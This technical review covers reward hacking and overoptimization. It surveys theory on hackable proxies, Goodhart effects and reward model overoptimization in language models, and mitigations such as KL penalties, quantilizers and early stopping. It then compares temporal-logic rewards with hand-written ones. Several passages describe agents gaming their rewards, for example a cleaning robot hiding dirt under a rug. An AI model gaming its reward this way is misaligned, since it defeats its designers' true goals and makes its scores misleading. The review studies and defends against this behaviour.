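### Can an imperfect score be safe to maximize?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines a stronger guarantee that doesn't depend on how errors are distributed. Under its definition, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if one policy has higher expected proxy reward than another but lower expected true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

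In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives the robot 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

The safe case disappears once the robot can act at random. Under the reward for the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing has a higher expected proxy reward than one that always cleans just the kitchen, 0.5 against 0, but a lower expected true value, 0.5 against 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomized policies, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or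 nearly deterministic policies are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't merely copy the true ranking, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently.

The theorem covers rewards that add up step by step in an environment with finitely many states and actions. An STL margin depends on the lowest or highest value reached during a run, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. But Skalse and colleagues give a simpler argument, for policies that can use memory, that also applies to scores assigned to whole trajectories.

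1. If a proxy and a true reward are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. Consider a robot that flips a biased coin at the start of each run and follows the best policy or the worst. Its expected score is a weighted average of the two policies' expected scores, whether a run's score is a sum or a minimum.
2. For any other policy, one coin weight gives the same expected proxy score, and one gives the same expected true value.
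3. If these weights differ, a coin with a weight between them does better than the other policy on one measure and worse on the other, so the pair is hackable. The weights must therefore be equal for every policy, which makes the two rankings identical.

An expected robustness margin is therefore hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the designer would. The same is true of the probability of satisfaction. Suppose a fast delivery is worth 10, a slow one 1 and a failure 0, and the specification requires only a delivery. A robot that is always slow satisfies the specification every time but averages only 1 per run, while a robot that is fast half the time and fails otherwise satisfies it half the time and averages 5 per run.

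A planner that compares single trajectories can avoid the problem by scoring each one as pass or fail. This score never reverses a true ranking if every trajectory that meets the specification is at least as good as every trajectory that violates it. Scoring by the size of the margin can still reverse a true ranking, because it also ranks passing trajectories against each other.

A proxy can be hackable even if an optimizer never finds the harmful exchange. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts behaviours with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to discover. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as occurring only if the optimized policy has a lower true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving.

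### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A specification can also fail through omission. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world in which a person cares about several attributes that compete for limited resources, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources on an attribute that raises its score.

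One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If all four are equal, each can reach 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the objective includes only the first two and no attribute can fall below zero. The optimizer then raises those two to about 7.1 each and cuts the other two to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1.

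Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two conditions under which the loss becomes arbitrarily large. First, at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any given level of utility, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means changing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute eventually adds less and less utility relative to the resources it requires.

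Their proofs assume that the objective is continuous and rises whenever any mentioned attribute rises. The minimum is continuous, but masking breaks the second assumption, because raising a margin that isn't the lowest leaves the minimum unchanged. The conclusion still largely holds, because the robot can spread the freed resources over all the mentioned margins, including the lowest. If draining the battery lets the robot raise every margin a little, maximizing the minimum will drain the battery.

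The argument fails when no amount of resources can raise the lowest margin, as with the locked door. It also fails once the score reaches its maximum, which is 0.5 for the robot. If two runs both reach 0.5, the score gives no incentive to waste or save energy.

### Why the true reward can rise before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible descriptions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each reward increases at a constant rate in some direction across it. If the directions for the proxy and true rewards are less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the shape at first raises both. When the optimizer reaches a side, it can only move along that side, and the true reward may then fall.

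Suppose the delivery robot spends a share x of its shift making wide detours around people and a share y delivering parcels, with x + y at most 1. Its score is 3x + y, and its true value is x + 3y.

| Stage | x | y | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shift becomes full | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Highest score | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

While the robot has idle time, it can make more deliveries and take more detours. Once its shift is full, it can raise the score only by replacing deliveries with detours.

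Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in small environments, such as grids and trees, with proxy rewards at various angles from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. This was less likely when the angle was small.

They also derive a rule for stopping early. If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, the optimizer should stop once the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum. That maximum is the length of the proxy's reward vector, reached when nothing blocks the optimizer's path. In the example, the gain per unit along the boundary is about 45% of the maximum, and the true angle is 53°. A designer who knew that angle would stop when the shift became full, because 45% is below sin 53°, which is 80%. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20° would continue,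 because sin 20° is only 34%, and would lose the deliveries.

When the bound on the angle is correct, the rule guarantees that the true reward never falls during training. It prevented every such fall in the experiments, but it often stopped training too soon and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

The rule is harder to apply to an STL margin because the geometry requires rewards that add up over states and actions. A designer could add the lowest margin so far, and any other history the formula needs, to the robot's state and give the whole score as a reward at the end, but this greatly enlarges the state space. The designer would also need to know θ, which a formal specification doesn't provide.

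### How the two curves part in practice

Gao and colleagues measured this divergence in 2022. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against the proxies using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

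They measured how far each optimized model had moved from the original using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy makes its own actions than the reference policy did. Always choosing something that the reference policy does once in 100 times gives a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

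- best-of-n: d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization but didn't overoptimize more.

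The simple model with independent normal errors can't produce a falling gold score. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models appeared mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that errors and true quality depend on each other. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a mechanism that would produce such dependence. In this mechanism, strong optimization leads to outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, and superficial features dominate the scores of those outputs. The same could happen to a graded specification whose predicates come from a learned person detector.

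*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same effect in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It also finds that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the theory. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over the reference policy is at most

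σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. The first limit exists because a small change in policy can't select very rare answers. The second exists because the data contain no information about answers that nobody compared. The best budget K therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. If p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 37%.

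Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for one based on √M. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, so this test doesn't settle the exact form. A hand-written STL formula has no M, but the limit would matter for a formula whose predicates or thresholds came from preference data.

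*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers much more capable agents. It establishes conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A fixed graded specification could be such an objective, though the delivery robot has few options and its setting is much simpler than the complex environments the paper considers.

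*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) separates catastrophe from ordinary failure using two reference values. The first is the value attained if nobody deploys the agent, and the second, typically far lower, is the value of a trajectory unrelated to human preferences. On this scale, the storeroom robot is a failure but not a catastrophe, because having it is about as good as having no robot.

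### Limiting the pressure

A common safeguard keeps the new policy close to a trusted reference by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the score. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can work if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Relaxing the penalty then raises the expected true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can gain an arbitrarily high expected score with almost no divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy produces an error above 1000 once in a million runs, with the 1/x² tail from the detector example. A policy that produces such errors in 1% of its runs has a divergence of only about 0.08,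 but its average score rises by about 20 with no improvement in true value. If scores lay between 0 and 1, changing 1% of the runs could raise the average by at most 0.01.

The designer must apply that ceiling to each run. Kwa and colleagues point out that if the designer squashes only the average score and keeps the KL penalty, heavy-tailed errors can still bring the squashed score close to its maximum with almost no divergence from the reference policy. The best policies under that objective are then about as useful as that policy.

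A quantilizer limits optimization pressure by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, such as the routes that human couriers take, rather than always choosing the highest score. Under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), no route's probability can exceed 1/q times its probability in the base distribution, so the expected harm can't rise by more than that factor either. If one courier route in 100,000 causes a collision, a quantilizer with q = 1% causes one at most once in 1000 choices on average, while a maximizer might choose the dangerous route every time.

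*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The designer needs to trust the heap as a whole but not any particular apple, so the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. The guarantee also applies to each choice separately, so a robot that made 1000 choices a day could still have about one collision a day.

Ties make the guarantee stronger. If 20% of courier routes get a perfect truth value and q is 1%, the closed-form definition divides the probability among all the perfect routes in proportion to how often couriers use them. Each becomes only 5 times as likely as before, so the harm can rise by a factor of at most 5, not 100. A ceiling on the score can therefore make it safer for a quantilizer, even though it makes the score useless for choosing the single best route.

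Setting q is the hard part. In the detector example, picking from the top 1 in 660 routes gives an average true value of 3.0, while picking from the top 1 in 22,000 gives 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a quantilizing agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that weaker optimization restricts all planning and execution, and is unlikely to be a worthwhile safeguard. It describes an alternative, myopic training, which ignores outcomes beyond a limited time horizon and so doesn't reward elaborate long-term schemes. Myopic training would suit a rule to keep a safe distance at every moment better than a rule to reach a goal eventually, because the system may reach the goal only after the horizon.

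Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that a person regularly give the robot a new objective during optimization, one that includes the attributes that matter most in the current state. In their model, this guarantees improvement if the robot changes the world slowly between updates, the robot never wastes resources, and the attributes don't all matter equally. For example, the designer of the delivery robot could add a battery requirement when energy use began to matter more than extra clearance. The guarantee also requires the designer to know which attributes matter most before the robot has sacrificed too much of them.

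## Have graded specifications been exploited less than hand-written rewards?

The theories of overoptimization apply to rewards in general, so a designer can't use them to determine whether a formal specification makes a safer reward than a hand-written formula. A fair experiment would train the same learner on both kinds of reward, judge the results by a measure not used in training, and repeat this at several levels of optimization pressure. None of the studies below does all three.

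### Robustness as a remedy for reward hacking

*Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (Li, Vasile and Belta, 2016) offered robustness margins as a remedy for reward hacking. Its example is an office robot that earns a reward for every mess it cleans up, and so learns to make a mess first. A margin can remove this particular incentive. The margin of "eventually the floor is clean" is the highest value reached at any moment, so dirtying the floor and cleaning it again adds nothing.

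Their first test used a simulated arm that had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles. The hand-written reward at each step was

−c₁d + c₂(o₁ + o₂),

where d is the distance to the goal, o₁ and o₂ are the distances to the obstacles, and c₁ and c₂ are weights. This reward allows compensation, because distance from the obstacles can make up for distance from the goal. Once the arm is far from all three, moving another unit away costs about c₁ and earns about 2c₂. If c₂ is more than half of c₁, the arm gains by leaving the goal behind.

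The formula that replaced this reward requires the arm to eventually stay within 0.2 of the goal and always stay outside both obstacles. The formula's margin is the smaller of the goal margin and the obstacle margin. The goal margin can't exceed 0.2, so the arm gains nothing by staying more than 0.2 away from the obstacles.

Li and colleagues searched for the best weights before comparing the two rewards. On this task, the tuned reward worked about as well as the margin. On a harder task, where the arm had to visit three goals in a fixed order, the margin did considerably better. But they scored every policy by its robustness margin, which favours the method that trains on it. They chose this measure because the margin is sound, but averaging it loses that soundness. They also did not report how many simulated runs succeeded.

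Their test on a physical robot had an independent measure of success. A Baxter robot had to put a slice of bread in a toaster without hitting the table or the toaster. It had to keep its gripper closed until it reached the slot and open afterwards. The policy trained on the margin succeeded in all 10 trials. The policy trained on a hand-written sum of distances and gripper errors failed because it never learned when to open the gripper.

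This is good evidence that the formula was easier to learn from, but the failure doesn't look like reward hacking. Li and colleagues tuned the weights by hand because they couldn't search exhaustively on a physical robot, so better weights might have worked. Each policy also had only 800 practice runs of about six seconds, which is little time to discover a loophole.

They also warned of the scale problem. The gripper reading ran from 0 to 100, so they rescaled it by hand.

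### A drifting cart

*Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) gives a clearer example of reward hacking. In the usual task of balancing a pole on a cart, the learner gets a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole is within 12° of upright and the cart is within 2 units of the centre. It can get the full reward while the cart drifts slowly to one side, as long as the episode ends before the cart reaches the limit.

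Their STL formula requires the pole to stay within 2° and the cart within 0.5 units, and the cart's speed to keep returning below 0.01. This changes the requirements as well as the form of the reward. They argue that equally strict limits in the hand-written reward would leave too few rewarded states and slow training. A cart that always moves at 0.009 still satisfies the speed rule, so only the position limit prevents it from drifting indefinitely.

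Balakrishnan and Deshmukh reported how long each learner kept the pole up and how much reward it earned from its own reward function. The learner trained on the formula kept the pole up for longer early in training. They did not report how far either cart drifted, so the experiment doesn't show that the formula removed the problem.

In a second experiment, a simulated drone flew to a target. The hand-written reward was a weighted sum of four penalties, while the formula required the drone to get within 5 cm of the target within 5 seconds and to turn slowly. The learner trained on the formula reached a higher normalized reward, but again each learner's score came from its own reward function. The program also computed the margin over windows of 100 steps, or half a second, so it couldn't check the five-second deadline, and the drone was learning a different task from the one the formula described.

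### Results on an independent measure

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, compared both earlier methods with rewards that experts had written for each task. They counted a run as successful if it met its safety requirements and reached its target, and did not use this measure in training. The table gives the percentage of 50 test runs that succeeded, with the percentage that were safe in brackets.

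| Task | Hand-written | Margin of whole run | Margin of short windows | Weighted sum | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a lap | 74 (74) | 32 (38) | 0 (0) | 75 (96) | 73 (97) |
| Follow a car | 97 (97) | 12 (94) | 0 (31) | 81 (82) | 99 (100) |
| Land a spacecraft | 72 (98) | 0 (92) | 49 (51) | 91 (94) | 91 (91) |
| Walk on flat ground | 99 (99) | 45 (96) | 0 (21) | 43 (43) | 96 (96) |
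| Walk over obstacles | 29 (84) | 0 (98) | 0 (55) | 3 (6) | 85 (85) |

The hand-written reward beat both margin-based rewards on every task. When the reward was the margin of the whole run, as in Li and colleagues' method, the learner was usually safe but rarely finished the task. The spacecraft avoided accidents in 92% of its runs but never landed successfully. Berducci and colleagues blame masking, which they say can occur even when the margins are on suitable scales.

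These failures are probably not exploits, because the margin of a whole run is sound. Any run that was unsafe or missed its target must have had a margin of zero or less, which is a poor score. The short-window method, from Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, adds up many local scores, so it doesn't guarantee that a failed run scores poorly. Berducci and colleagues observed that some policies trained on margins put the target ahead of safety, but they don't report the learners' own scores, which would show whether crashing raised them.

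Their hierarchical method sorts requirements into safety, target and comfort. Safety requirements score 0 or 1. Scores for the others rise towards 1 as the violation shrinks and stay at 1 once the requirement is met, so the learner gains nothing by exceeding it. The program multiplies each score by the scores of all the more important requirements, then adds the results to get Ψ. A car that hits a wall therefore gets no credit for smooth steering. At each step, the learner receives the change in Ψ, plus 1 if it is at the target. Moving towards the target and back earns nothing overall, because the changes cancel out.

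Berducci and colleagues prove that adding the changes in Ψ leaves the best policy the same as under the target reward alone, so a perfect optimizer would have no incentive to improve comfort. Comfort did improve in their robot experiments, perhaps because the learner multiplied future rewards by 0.99 per step. With that discount, the changes don't cancel exactly, which leaves an extra reward of 0.01Ψ at each step.

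Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) extended the work to eight tasks in *HPRS*. They tuned the settings of one of their two learning algorithms on the original hand-written rewards, which may have given those rewards an advantage.

### Fuzzy rewards in twelve environments

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, compared hand-written rewards with reward monitors, programs that track a formula during a run and issue a reward at each step. Their quantitative monitors use fuzzy truth values, while their Boolean monitors use only true and false. They evaluated the results with a measure of task completion, defined for each environment, that the learner did not see. The table gives the average of this measure over training, as a percentage.

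| Environment | Hand-written | Boolean | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cart and pole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Island navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| Average of all 12 | 63.0 | 43.1 | 54.8 |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in 11 of the 12 environments, so grading helped. But the hand-written reward beat the quantitative monitor in nine of the 12. It did better even in the cart and pole environment, where task completion was the mean of the same two quantities that the monitor's formulas used.

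Part of the gap may arise because some hand-written rewards used information the learner could not observe, while Adalat and Belardinelli used only what it could. Averaging over all of training also penalizes slow learning, so a low average does not necessarily mean that a learner found a loophole. Three of the environments came from DeepMind's safety gridworlds, but Adalat and Belardinelli did not use the environments in that collection that were designed to provoke reward gaming.

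### Reward machines

A reward machine tracks which stage of a task the learner has reached and sets the reward accordingly. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, used STL formulas to decide when the machine moves to the next stage. They tested this in a grid world where the learner had to pick up a key and then open a door, and where the environment's original reward pays only for opening the door. On the largest grid, learners trained with the reward machine averaged 0.98 on the original reward, compared with 0.20 for ordinary training. The original reward measured success accurately here, but it was hard to learn from rather than easy to exploit.

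Gómez Ruiz and colleagues saw a failure closer to a loophole in their second task. A cart had to visit region A and then stay in region B while balancing a pole. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 while in B. Some learners stopped at A and kept collecting 2 per step. After the researchers added a formula that ends the episode if the cart stays left of centre for too long, the learners completed the full task in all ten training runs.

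Stopping at A was a local optimum that the reward correctly ranked below success. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so stopping there earns at most 1000, while a successful run earns about 3000. A stronger optimizer would be more likely to find the better policy. The repair was much like patching a hand-written reward, because the researchers had to recognize the bad behaviour before they could write a formula against it.

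Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, instead derived the machine from the STL formula, aiming to maximize the probability of satisfaction rather than the expected margin. In five simulated environments, the learner had to move right, then left, return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit, and stay within safe limits. They judged each policy on 100 test runs by its average margin and the share of runs that satisfied the formula.

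Within 400,000 steps, learners trained with the reward machine satisfied the formula in all or nearly all runs. Learners trained directly on the margin did much worse, even when they could see the whole history of the run. They usually reached lower margins too, so they were failing to optimize the score rather than exploiting it. Learners trained with a version of the machine without graded information satisfied the formula about as often as those trained with the graded version, but usually by smaller margins.

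Bozkurt and colleagues removed the environments' original rewards, so their experiment compares two uses of a formal specification and says nothing about hand-written rewards.

### Hiding dirt under a rug

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built an environment with a known gap between the proxy and the true objective. A robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, of which four are dirty and one holds a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy counts the cells where a sensor detects no dirt, and the true reward counts the pieces of dirt delivered to the bin.

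After 500 episodes of training on the proxy, the robot scored 23 out of 24 and delivered nothing. This proxy is effectively a soft-constraint total, with one point for each cell that satisfies "looks clean". The rug would also satisfy an STL formula that used the same sensor, such as "eventually every cell looks clean".

Osei's remedy subtracts 2 each time the robot covers dirt, and another 2 if it is still holding dirt when the episode ends. The retrained robot again scored 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Osei states that it also no longer abandoned dirt, but the paper records one penalized event and no covering for this run, so the robot must have been holding an undelivered piece at the end.

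Every piece of dirt that the robot removes from view is delivered, covered or still in its grip, so the gain in the proxy equals deliveries plus penalized events. Subtracting 2 for each event leaves deliveries minus events. Although the learner is never given the true reward, its training reward therefore contains the same information, apart from some extra guidance towards the dirt and the bin. The remedy depends on the designer knowing in advance every way to cheat.

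Retraining also used 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the experiment can't show the effect of the penalty alone.

### What a formal specification provides

Requirements written as a formula, such as "keep the gripper closed until it reaches the slot", are easier to check than three weights in a sum. For example, one of Li and colleagues' formulas includes a rule they translate as "don't revisit goals". As written, the rule requires the arm to be outside a goal on every step after it first enters, so even a two-step visit breaks it. A careful reader can find this mistake without running the robot.

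The numerical score needs checking too. Li and colleagues print a score for the toaster task that combines "not hitting the table" and "not hitting the toaster" with a maximum, where the rules require a minimum. With a maximum, the gripper could hit the toaster without penalty as long as it was clear of the table. This is probably a misprint, because they describe a penalty for entering the toaster region. Bozkurt and colleagues also print a maximum in their definition of "and". A designer who copied either expression would get an unsafe reward.

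Taking the minimum also means the designer doesn't have to set trade-off weights, although rescaling a margin by hand, as Li and colleagues did with the gripper reading, has much the same effect as choosing a weight. Other designs use explicit weights. Adalat and Belardinelli gave the two cart-and-pole formulas weights of 2 and 4, and Gómez Ruiz and colleagues adjusted rewards and penalties by hand to balance speed, safety and lane choice in a driving task.

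The clearest benefit of a specification is that designers can check whether a run satisfies it separately from the run's score. Berducci and colleagues could count safe, completed runs for every reward, including the hand-written ones. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues kept some formulas out of training and used them only to evaluate the driver. A designer can therefore use a specification to detect exploitation without training on its degree of satisfaction.

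### Missing requirements and bad predicates

That verdict covers only what the specification contains, and a car can satisfy requirements about walls and laps while speeding and jerking. When Berducci and colleagues removed the comfort requirements from the lap-driving task, the car kept to the speed limit 36% of the time, compared with 99% with them. Its controls were smooth 32% of the time instead of 70%.

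A bad predicate can mislead the learner even when the list of requirements is complete. Adalat and Belardinelli found that measuring distance to the goal in a grid world could encourage the learner to explore the wrong areas, because the measure ignored obstacles. They often used true-or-false predicates there instead. A hand-written reward based on the same distance would have the same fault, and a sensor that can't detect what is under a rug would make either kind of reward inaccurate.

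### The missing comparison

No study here compares a graded specification with a hand-written reward under varying optimization pressure and reports both the learner's score and its true performance. Berducci and colleagues, like Adalat and Belardinelli, plot an independent measure during training but don't show each learner's own score alongside it, so a designer can't see whether the score kept rising after true performance stopped improving.

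Limited training is another obstacle. Berducci and colleagues used between one and three million steps per task in their 2021 experiments, and many of the learners trained on margins still hadn't learned to satisfy their formulas, so they are unlikely to show what happens under strong optimization of the margin. A better test would keep training both learners long after they first succeed, and measure something that neither reward includes, such as how closely a delivery robot passes people when its distance sensor is wrong.
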